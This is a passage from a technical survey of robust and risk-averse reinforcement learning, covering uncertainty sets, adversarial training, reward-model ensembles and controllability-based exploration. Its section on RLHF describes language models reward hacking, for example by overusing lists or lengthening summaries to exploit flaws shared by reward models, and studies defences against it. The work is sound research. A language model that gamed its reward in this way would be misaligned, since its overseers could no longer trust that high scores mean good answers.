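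Planning is efficient if each factor can vary independently of the others. In each sweep, the algorithm finds the worst version of every factor for the current value estimates, then picks the best action in each state. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that at least one optimal robust policy is deterministic, so a hospital would not need to randomise treatment.

In the simplest example, two states share a single factor. Suppose the states are two severity scores, and patients at either score have the same chance of crashing in the next six hours. Waiting is worth 100 if the patient does not crash and 0 otherwise, and a transfer is worth 87.5. For each score, the records contain 400 six-hour periods, with 40 crashes.

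| Method | Highest plausible chance of a crash | Worst-case value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 10% | 90 | Wait |
| Separate 95% intervals | 12.9% | 87.1 | Transfer |
| One interval for the shared factor | 12.1% | 87.9 | Wait |

With separate intervals, the opponent can raise the chance of a crash to 12.9% at both scores, as if both sets of records were equally misleading. The shared interval is based on all 800 periods and excludes this case, so the planner becomes less cautious and leaves the patient on the ward.

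The whole benefit in this example comes from the narrower interval. If the planner applied it to each score separately, the opponent would choose 12.1% at both, and the result would be the same. In general, if rewards do not depend on the next state, a change to a factor that is bad for one state is bad for every state that uses it. Linking the states then does not restrict the opponent, so a rectangular set can always reproduce the worst cases of such a factor model. Factor models reduce caution only if they lead the planner to use a smaller set.

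### Tests of the factor model

Goyal and Grand-Clement compared factor sets with s-rectangular sets on a drug-dosage problem with five states of health, a death state and three doses. The table gives their results for the largest errors they tried, 0.09 in any one probability. The nominal policy scores 100 under the estimated model.

| | Factor set | S-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case | 35.6 | 31.5 |
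| Robust policy, worst case | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Robust policy, estimated model | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Robust policy, average over random linked errors | 91.3 | 87.3 |
| Robust policy, average over random independent errors | 73.8 | 64.9 |

The factor policy did better than the s-rectangular policy under the estimated model and under both kinds of random error. But it gave up 7 points under the estimated model to gain only 1 in the worst case, while the s-rectangular policy gave up 10 to gain 7. In a second problem, about when to repair a machine, the factor policy was identical to the nominal policy.

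These tests do not separate the effect of shared causes from the effect of a smaller uncertainty set. In the machine problem, the opponent could change the probabilities for a chosen action by √2 times as much in total with the s-rectangular set as with the factor set. The nominal policy's worst-case loss differed by nearly the same ratio, at 14.5 points with the s-rectangular set and 10.0 with the factor set.

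The ICU study has a similar weakness. Its narrower factor set used the smallest margin found at any score, while its sa-rectangular set used each score's own margin. The wider factor set raised simulated mortality as much as the sa-rectangular set did. Factor sets are a reasonable way to use medical knowledge about common causes, but the evidence that they make robust policies less conservative is weaker than it looks.

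### Breaking ties among robust policies

Several policies may have the same worst-case value but perform differently under other models. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a standard planner may return any of them. When flying a drone, for example, it makes sense to choose the policy that also does well in better weather, because the wind is not adversarial.

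A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. In a two-state example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability x and another with probability 2x, where x is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case x is 0, so every policy has a robust value of 0. But the second action is better whenever x is positive. At x = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action has a value of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for always choosing the first.

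Their algorithm first finds all the optimal robust policies. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest value under the most favourable model. If some still tie, it compares how quickly their values change as the model moves from the worst case towards the best.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids where a robot sometimes slips and stays in place. Each move comes in two versions. One has a fixed chance of slipping, and the other's chance may be lower but is never higher. PRISM, a widely used planning tool, chose the better version in 21% to 90% of states, depending mainly on which version came first in the input. With the tie-break, it chose the better version in every state. On grids with 10,000 states, PRISM took about 54 to 61 seconds with the tie-break and 49 to 55 without it.

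The tie-break doesn't make the worst-case outcome any worse, so planners have little reason not to use it. However, it only helps when policies tie exactly in the worst case, and Abate and colleagues built their grids to contain such ties. The method still rejects a policy that is slightly worse in the worst case but much better everywhere else. Abate and colleagues suggest extending it to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case.

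### A portfolio of policies and a selector

Much of a robust policy's caution comes from having to choose one policy before seeing which model is true. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes preparing several policies in advance and letting a selector choose among them as evidence arrives. It evaluates a portfolio by its regret, which is the largest performance gap, under any of the models, between the best possible policy for that model and the best policy in the portfolio.

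Suppose a motor slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and a controller with setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is 0.5, and its largest regret is 0.25, when p is 0 or 1. A portfolio of 0, 0.5 and 1 lowers the largest regret to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings lower it to 1/64.

Finding the best portfolio is computationally hard in general, so Engelen and colleagues use an approximate method. They divide the range of each uncertain parameter into ten parts, which gives 100 cells for two parameters, and compute the best policy for the middle of each cell. They then estimate each policy's regret in every cell, group policies with similar results, and keep one from each group.

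The tests used simulated drones with uncertain wind and unreliable controls, and a data centre with uncertain cooling and outside conditions. The table shows the largest regret over 1,000 random models, averaged over three repetitions.

| Number of policies | Drone, smallest grid | Drone, largest grid | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
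| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

A second policy removed much of the regret, but even a single policy lost less than 1% of the highest possible value, which is 100 for the drones and 2,080 for the data centre. That single policy also came from the grouping method, and Engelen and colleagues do not report the regret of an ordinary worst-case policy. The tests therefore do not show how much conservatism a portfolio removes.

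Regret also doesn't account for the trials needed to find the right policy. The selector tries the policies in turn, records their returns, and favours whichever could still turn out to be the best. In the data centre with ten policies, it had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each, though by then the policy it recommended was almost as good as the best.

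A hospital could not easily use this approach, because every trial would mean applying a transfer rule to real patients. The construction would also need changes, since dividing each of the ICU model's 130 probability ranges into ten parts would create far too many cells to compute.

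## Driving agents and language models that treat disagreement as risk

Grand-Clément and colleagues could put a margin around every uncertain probability in the ICU model because it had only ten severity scores. An agent that drives from camera images has far too many states for that, so its designers need a substitute for the uncertainty set. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) uses two substitutes, an adversary that tries to make the car crash and a penalty on actions for which ten value estimates disagree.

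### Training against an adversary

The adversary comes from earlier work on robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies trained in simulation to keep working on real machines, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulator's. They considered it infeasible to list every possible mismatch, but many mismatches act like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the robot's motion where it touches the ground. They therefore trained each simulated robot together with a second agent that pushes on parts of the robot's body, such as a foot or the torso, and receives the negative of the robot's reward.

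Training alternates between improving the robot's policy over several updates, with the adversary's held fixed, and improving the adversary's policy, with the robot's held fixed. If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to cope only with that adversary's behaviour.

The limit on the adversary's force corresponds to the size of the uncertainty set. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the robot can never succeed and training becomes unstable. Exact robust planning calculates the worst case, but here the adversary has to learn where to push and isn't guaranteed to find the worst push. The robot has therefore only withstood the attacks its adversary found.

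Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task against an adversary and compared them with policies from TRPO, a standard policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. On four simulated robots, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average, even when nothing disturbed them during the test. TRPO had evidently not found the best policy, like the plain policy gradient in Liu and colleagues' portfolio test, so part of the benefit came from better training rather than caution.

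### Ten value estimates and a reward for staying on the road

Pinto and colleagues' adversary lowers the average reward and has no special incentive to cause rare disasters. Pan and colleagues wanted an adversary that looks for crashes. Their driver is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It takes the last four camera images as input and has ten output branches, called heads, which share the layers that process the images. Each head learns from a different random sample of the recorded steps, so their estimates should agree in common situations and differ in rare ones.

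During training, the driver ranks actions by their estimated value minus λ times the variance of the estimates from its network's ten heads. The adversary has a network of the same kind and ranks actions by its own estimated value plus λ times the variance. Both use λ = 0.1. Suppose all the driver's heads estimate the value of braking at 1, while five estimate overtaking at 4 and the other five at −1. Overtaking has the higher mean, 1.5, but its variance is 6.25, so it scores 0.875 against 1 for braking, and the driver brakes.

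The driver trains alone for the first 550,000 steps, because it never earned any reward when an adversary was present from the start. The adversary then takes control for one step after every ten of the driver's. It can choose any action the driver can, such as steer right and accelerate.

The reward for a step is

0.025v × (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w),

where v is the speed, α is the angle between the car's motion and the road, p is the distance from the centre of the road and w is the road's width. A car that drives straight along the centre earns 0.025v. One that drives along the edge earns nothing, and neither does one that crosses the centre at 45 degrees. If the car is damaged or stuck, the reward is −2.5 instead, which is much larger in size than the reward for an ordinary step. This gives even an agent that maximises average reward a strong reason to avoid crashes.

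Pan and colleagues tested the drivers on a simulated racetrack in three conditions: without interference, with one random action after every ten actions by the driver, and with a trained adversary that acted equally often. The table gives the best average crash penalty per episode. An average of −0.1 corresponds to one penalty of −2.5 every 25 episodes.

| Training | No interference | Random actions | Trained adversary |
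|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, variance terms for both agents | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance penalty made little difference against a trained adversary if the driver had practised only with random actions. Practising with an adversary halved the crash penalty, and adding the variance terms cut the remainder by nine tenths. But those terms made the driver more cautious and also led the adversary to seek out situations that the driver's training had covered poorly, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Any driver tested against the adversary it had trained with would also have had an advantage over the others.

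Another reason to credit the adversary is that the driver ignored the variance in the tests and took the action with the highest mean estimate. During training, the penalty only affects which actions the driver tries, and so which situations it learns about. It is not part of the values that the heads learn.

Gehring and Precup's objection about the value function does not apply to this variance penalty, because the heads learn from the original reward. It does apply to the adversary, because the heads estimate the expected return of a drive in which the adversary controls the car at every eleventh step, and nobody can recover the values for an undisturbed drive from those estimates.

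### Disagreement is not the spread of returns

Pan and colleagues call the variance of the heads "risk" and present it as a practical replacement for Tamar and colleagues' variance critic, although the two measure different things.

Suppose one road gives a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the driver has taken it thousands of times. Every head estimates its value at 5, so the variance of the estimates is 0, although the variance of the return is 25. Another road always gives a return of 5, but the driver has hardly ever taken it. Five heads estimate its value at 2 and five at 8, so the variance of the estimates is 9, although the return does not vary. A penalty on disagreement steers the driver away from the second road and has no effect on the first.

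The penalty therefore addresses parametric uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce, even though it has the form of a variance. It shrinks as the heads learn. If they all correctly predict that a manoeuvre ends in a crash once in a hundred attempts, the driving agent counts only the average effect of those crashes on its return. By contrast, the penalty on per-step variance for simulated robots remains however much the agent learns.

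Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ten heads that share most of their layers can all make the same error, and the variance of their predictions is then small.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

The same idea appears in language model training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, so the uncertainty is about the reward instead of the transition probabilities.

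A reward model is most reliable for answers like those it was trained on. As the language model changes during training, it starts to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, and eventually their scores keep rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models instead of one and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when λ = 0.5.

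| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 4.52 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.92 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Each rule picks a different answer. The mean picks C. The lowest score picks A, because no model rates it below 5, and rules out C, because one reward model's low score is enough to reject an answer. The variance penalty picks B, the answer on which the models agree most. As before, its choice depends on λ: it would pick C for any λ below about 0.14, and A for λ between about 0.14 and 0.3.

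The variance penalty also counts high scores against an answer. If the 9 for answer A rose to 12, its penalised score would fall from 4.52 to 2.48. This was a flaw when the penalty applied to returns, because it made agents refuse reward after good luck. It is easier to defend for reward-model scores, because when one reward model gives a much higher score than four others, the most likely explanation is that the language model has found a weakness in that reward model.

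### What the ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues could not afford to ask human raters about every answer, so they followed a method introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton and used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the training data for the smaller reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters, and later to score the results. In some tests, they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

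They first tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. At n = 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. With those labels, quality eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the cautious rules.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model, measured by relative entropy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably lower quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered quality.

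The variance penalty helped because, without it, the language model drifted towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the penalty. Four or five reward models worked better than three, and the results were not sensitive to λ.

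### Errors that all the reward models share

Coste and colleagues' five reward models started from copies of the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this shared starting point limits what an ensemble can detect. They pretrained five networks from scratch, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models for each task and network size.

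The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining also worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, judged by a larger reward model, the chosen summaries beat those of the original language model in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not.

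Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked worse overall than the other rules, and that the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only on the summarising task with smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues used small models and noisy labels, which may therefore have favoured cautious rules.

Using the lowest score also requires the reward models to score from a common baseline. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so scores of 1 and 3 fit the data as well as scores of 101 and 103. If each reward model has its own offset, the lowest score depends on the offsets instead of the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by pulling all the scores towards zero during training.

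Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not stop reward hacking. When the language model was trained to be helpful, it learned to use lists in about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. When it was trained to summarise, it doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the original. When it was trained to be factual, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All five reward models rewarded these changes, so neither the lowest score nor a variance penalty would have flagged them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is useful for borderline answers, but that the models extrapolate in the same way to answers unlike any in their training data.

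Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five models lowers the variance of the error to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. The average variance among the five scores is 0.4, so the disagreement understates the error that remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, whose disagreement contains information about each judge's own errors but none about an error they all share.

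Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if reward models are independent and right on average, the true quality reached by training on their mean approaches the quality reached with the true reward as models are added. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, the result converges instead to what the biased reward would produce.

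Harder optimisation worsens an error shared by all the reward models. With a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal fine-tuned model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a good answer worth 1 or a bad one worth 0, and every reward model scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad one by 2. The fine-tuned model is then exp(1/β) times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one, and this ratio grows as β is lowered to optimise harder.

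| Drift penalty weight β | Chance of the good answer, true reward | Chance of the good answer, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% |

A smaller drift penalty brings the model closer to perfect performance if the reward is right and closer to total failure if it is wrong. Adding reward models with the same error doesn't change either outcome. Unlike an ensemble of such models, the drift penalty limits the damage even when nobody has noticed the error.

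### Newer and cheaper ensembles

The cautious rules turn out to be versions of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, combine the scores as

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the reward models and β is again the weight of the drift penalty. For very large β this equals the mean, and for β near zero it equals the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of its series expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the penalty of 0.5 in the example corresponds to β = 1.

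With β = 1, the full formula gives answer A a score of 5.22, B 4.91 and C 3.58, so A ranks first, whereas B ranked first under the variance penalty. The full formula does not penalise A for its lone 9, and raising that 9 to 12 barely changes A's score. The variance penalty is therefore a good approximation only when the reward models' scores differ little compared with β.

Recent work also tries to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need, since five separate reward models take five times as much of both as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes reward models that share one network and differ only in a final linear layer, and it uses the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) goes further by using a single reward model and estimating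 its uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes its uncertainty estimates either from an ensemble or from prompting a language model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining made more of the same mistakes, which is a reason for concern about shared networks in particular.

Human raters can disagree too, and a single reward model loses this information because it learns something like their average opinion. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when either the value estimates or the raters disagree. In simulated control tasks, this lowered the number of reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. Disagreement among raters provides separate information, but it does not reveal mistakes that the raters share either.

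In all of these methods, the ordinary estimate (the mean score of the reward models) is available at every step, so the designer can compare it with the cautious score for any answer.

### How long robust policy gradients take

Methods that use adversaries or ensembles lack the guarantee that an explicit uncertainty set provides. A policy gradient method can keep this guarantee if the designer can find the worst model in the set quickly enough, since the worst model changes with every policy update.

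*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the worst model when an Lp distance limits the errors separately for each state, or for each state and action. This model shifts probability in the same direction everywhere, from next states with high values to those with low values. For the L2 distance, the formula subtracts the average value from each state's value and scales the result to length 1.

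In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, subtracting the average leaves 5, 0 and −5, which scale to 0.71, 0 and −0.71. With a limit of 0.1, the opponent changes the probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.129, 0.5 and 0.371. Because the direction of this change is the same for every state and action, the planner can calculate how often the agent would visit each state under the worst model by correcting the ordinary visit frequencies. It can then compute the robust gradient without searching for the worst case.

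The table shows running times on randomly generated MDPs, relative to the ordinary methods. The figures for value iteration come from *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023).

| Method for L1 sets | Policy gradient update | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, sa-rectangular | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Formula, s-rectangular | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
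| Linear programming, sa-rectangular | 326 to 925 | 1,438 to 16,714 |
| Linear programming, s-rectangular | 77 to 5,343 | 72,625 to 4,904,004 |

For L5 and L10 sets, which need bisection, a robust gradient update took up to about five times as long as an ordinary one, but less than twice as long in the largest problems, which had 500 states. A general linear-programming solver is a weak baseline because sorting also solves the inner problem for L1 sets quickly. The comparison with ordinary policy gradients matters more, and it largely answers Gehring and Precup's objection about computation for these sets.

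The formula is fast, but it does not stop probabilities from falling below zero. If the estimated probability of the best next state had been 0.05, the shift in the example would have made it −0.02. Kumar and colleagues concede that their sets may include absurd models and make policies needlessly conservative. They also rely on earlier proofs that such updates reach the best policy, but Kitamura and colleagues now list whether they do so for s-rectangular sets as an open question.

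The timings come from small MDPs with a known nominal model, so they do not carry over directly to driving agents or language models. An agent that learns from experience would have to estimate the correction to the visit frequencies, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how to do this without bias. They suggest combining the method with deep networks as future work. The method's critic learns robust values, so the ordinary value function would need a separate calculation.

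### Testing robustness to several kinds of disruption

Researchers have often tested a robust method only on the kind of disturbance it was built for. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that such tests can be narrow or tailored to the method. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of cooperating agents.

A tester can disrupt the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disruption may be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in a robot's body or an outside disturbance such as wind. For example, the robot's torso may be 0.3 units long in training and 0.5 in testing. One attacker is a language model that receives the task description, current state and reward, and returns a false state for the agent to act on.

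Only some of these disruptions fit the robust MDPs described so far. An uncertainty set can represent a longer torso or a motor that sometimes fails, because both change the transition probabilities. But a false observation hides the true state from the agent, so a policy that is optimal for the worst transition model may still choose the wrong action.

Gu and colleagues tested ordinary, robust, safety-constrained and multi-agent learning methods. On the harder tasks, these methods often performed poorly even when only one part of the process was disrupted. Gu and colleagues argue that existing robust policies are weak partly because each is typically designed to guard against a single type of disruption.

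## A helicopter agent that learns value and caution separately

Many exploration methods give an agent a bonus for trying actions it knows little about. That is risky in a helicopter, where a single bad action can cause a crash. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) instead gave their agent a bonus for choosing actions whose results it can predict. The agent learns ordinary values and predictability separately, and combines them only when it picks an action.

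### Controllability

Gehring and Precup's measure of predictability is controllability, which is minus the average size of the temporal-difference error δ after action a in state s:

C(s, a) = −E|δ|

The highest possible controllability is 0. In the fishing-boat example with correct values, a trip north gives an error of 0.125 three times in four and −0.375 otherwise, so its controllability is −0.19. Selling a full net always goes as predicted, so its controllability is 0.

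Controllability is based on the average size of the error, not the average squared error, because a few extreme errors can dominate an estimate of the variance. It is also in the same units as reward, so rescaling the rewards does not change the agent's choices.

The agent already calculates δ to update its values. It then makes one more update,

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a)),

where the step size α′ is smaller than the one for the values, so that the values settle first. If C is −0.19, α′ is 0.1 and the next trip misses the shoal, C falls to −0.21.

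Learning caution separately adds a constant amount of work per step when the agent uses a table of states and actions. When it uses features, it needs a second set of weights as large as the first, and the added work grows in proportion to the number of features, as does the work of learning values.

The agent usually picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a),

where Q is the estimated value and ω sets how much predictability counts. Occasionally it picks an action at random.

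Early in training, low controllability often indicates that an action is unfamiliar, and later it mostly indicates that the action's outcomes are random. However, if C starts at zero, an action the agent has never tried initially looks perfectly predictable.

### Slippery squares

Gehring and Precup first tested the rule on an 18-by-18 grid with a goal and several slippery patches. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1. A step from a slippery square gives a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1.

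The experiment consisted of 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each. The cautious agent learned faster than the ordinary one, and its returns varied less. Its controllability estimates correctly marked the slippery patches. Intermediate values of ω gave the most consistent value estimates.

### Hovering in the wind

In the main experiment, an agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering over a point in random wind. The state was 12 numbers describing the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rotation. The agent set four controls, each at one of four levels, so it had 256 possible actions. It received a penalty at every step for its distance from the point, and a larger one if it crashed or drifted away, especially early in the flight.

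The agent described each state with 4,608 features and had a separate weight for each combination of feature and action, about 1.2 million weights. It needed the same number again to learn controllability.

Gehring and Precup ran each version of the agent 50 times. They tuned the step size for the ordinary agent (ω = 0) and reused it for the others, which if anything favoured the ordinary agent. Both cautious versions flew significantly longer than the ordinary agent. The version with ω = 50 improved drastically during the learning phase, but it explored too little and settled on a suboptimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time but did not test this. They published the flight times only as a chart, and flight time does not measure how close the helicopter stayed to its target.

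They attribute the faster learning to the nature of the task. One bad action is enough to crash the helicopter, while staying in the air takes many good ones, so an agent that avoids crashes collects more experience. It can also postpone an unfamiliar action without losing much, since many sequences of actions lead back to the same state. Caution would probably help less in a task where the agent has to take a risk to find any reward.

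### The two criticisms

Gehring and Precup contrast their method with robust MDPs and mean-variance optimisation. They object that this work uses a joint criterion of mean and variance, which is "significantly more expensive to optimize", and that it does not learn the value function separately, so the optimal values and policies cannot be recovered later. The only work they cite for either objection is Mannor and Tsitsiklis's 2011 paper.

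Robust MDPs ignore variance, so they do not use a joint criterion of mean and variance. Some robust problems are still NP-hard, because the uncertainty links different states. The aircraft planner had no such links and took only 2.2 times as long as the ordinary one.

For mean-variance optimisation, Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof supports the first objection if the planner wants the exact optimum. But Gehring and Precup compare the computation needed to find that optimum with the computation needed for a rule that does not find it. Methods that find only a local optimum can also take little computation. A second-moment critic, for example, needs just one more update per step, as their rule does.

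The second objection does not fit the cited paper well. Mannor and Tsitsiklis assume a known model, so their planner learns nothing and can always calculate the ordinary optimal values from it.

It also wasn't true of every learning method in 2013. *TD Algorithm for the Variance of Return and Mean-Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi, 2001) had already presented a method for learning the variance of the return. The method belongs to a family that learns the ordinary values first and uses their errors to estimate the variance.

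The objection does apply to a critic trained on the adjusted reward, whose values include the penalty, and to a robust value function, which includes the allowance for model error.

### The values of a cautious policy

Gehring and Precup write that in their own method "the optimal values are not polluted by controlability values". This is only partly true, because their agent learns with Sarsa, an algorithm whose temporal-difference error is

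δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent actually chooses next. The agent uses controllability to choose a′, so its caution affects the values it learns for earlier actions.

Suppose an agent in state X can toss a fair coin for 10 or 0, or take a guaranteed 4. With ω = 0.5, the toss scores 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent takes the 4. It still learns from occasional random tosses that the toss is worth 5. But for an earlier action that leads to X, Sarsa learns a value of about 4 instead of the optimal 5, because the agent usually takes the 4 there.

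If the earlier state also offered a guaranteed 4.5, an agent that later set ω to 0 would take it and miss the better option until further learning corrected the value. Sarsa therefore preserves the cautious policy's ordinary values, which show how much that policy earns on average, but not the optimal values. Gehring and Precup acknowledge that the influence of controllability would have to fade over time for the agent to reach the optimum.

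Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, would avoid this problem. It learns about the best policy while following another one, because its update uses the highest Q(s′, a′) instead of the value of the action chosen. In the example, it would learn the correct value of 5 for the earlier action. If the values are stored in a table, they converge to the optimal ones whatever ω is, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

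A cautious agent rarely visits risky states, so it has little data about them. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, note that off-policy learning with neural networks works poorly when the agent's behaviour differs too much from the policy it is learning about. Their agent has one critic for the unchanged reward and another for the size of the first critic's errors. Unlike the cautious agent, it seeks out large errors, but it faces the same difficulty.

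To limit the difference, a reward-seeking policy and an error-seeking policy each propose an action. The agent chooses between the two at random, favouring the one with the larger advantage, as estimated by the proposing policy's own critic. If one proposal has an advantage of 2 and the other has an advantage of 0, the agent picks the first 88% of the time. Combined with a standard off-policy algorithm, the method performed well without retuning on tasks with frequent rewards, rare rewards and rewards that discouraged exploration.

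Griesbach and D'Eramo also found that an agent rewarded for the sum of its errors has an incentive not to finish a task, because it stops accumulating errors once the task ends. They instead reward the agent for the largest discounted error in a run. An agent penalised for the sum of its errors would have an incentive to end a run early, even by crashing.

### Risk beyond the next step

Gehring and Precup's rule uses only the error that immediately follows an action. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors. The first ends with a reward of 10 or 0, with equal probability, and the second ends with a certain reward of 4. With correct values, entering either corridor produces no error, so both choices have a controllability of 0. The agent enters the first corridor however large ω is, and its return has a variance of 25.

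The slippery grid has the same structure, because the random reward comes when the agent leaves a slippery square. Stepping onto one always gives a reward of −1, so with correct values the rule would not discourage it. The agent probably learned to avoid slippery squares because its values were never exactly correct. With a step size of 0.1, the random rewards make a slippery square's estimated value fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which produces errors on the step onto that square.

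The rule also does not minimise the variance of the return. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-stage example, an agent could reach zero variance by refusing a guaranteed reward after good luck. Taking and refusing that reward are equally predictable, so Gehring and Precup's agent always takes it, and the variance stays at 0.25. The rule avoids the odd refusals of the mean-variance criterion only because it ignores how rewards at different steps combine.

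Gehring and Precup tried a version that looks further ahead by adding the discounted controllability of the next step. They used it in a small task with two paths to a goal, identical except that one contained a state the agent could recognise with certainty. Controllability helped the agent settle on that path sooner. In a separate comparison without the look-ahead, ω = 0.5 gave better results than ω = 0, and a very large ω slowed learning.

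### Safe option-critic

Precup and two colleagues later applied controllability to options, which are short routines with their own policy and their own rule for stopping, such as "go to the next room". In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) redefined controllability as minus the average squared error and built it into the objective. The agent learns its options by maximising

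Q(s₀, o₀) + ψC(s₀, o₀),

where s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of a run and ψ is the weight on controllability. The critic still learns from the unchanged reward, so the ordinary values of the current policy remain available.

The penalty covers only the starting state and option, so it can miss risk later in a run, as in the corridor example. This matters little if runs can start anywhere, as in the first test, a grid of four rooms with a patch of random rewards between −15 and 15. The agent with ψ = 0.05 went around the patch, and its returns varied less than those of an agent without the penalty.

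They also trained agents on three Atari games for 80 million frames. The table gives average scores over 100 games, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | No penalty | Best penalty weight | ψ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599), ψ = 0.10 | 2,290 (855) |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212), ψ = 0.10 | 459 (108) |
| Q*bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347), ψ = 0.05 | 298 (134) |

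The best weight raised the average score in every game and made scores more consistent in two of them. But Jain and colleagues chose the weight separately for each game from four values. In Q*bert, the gain was only about as large as its standard error, and too large a weight gave very poor results.

### The squared error as a reward

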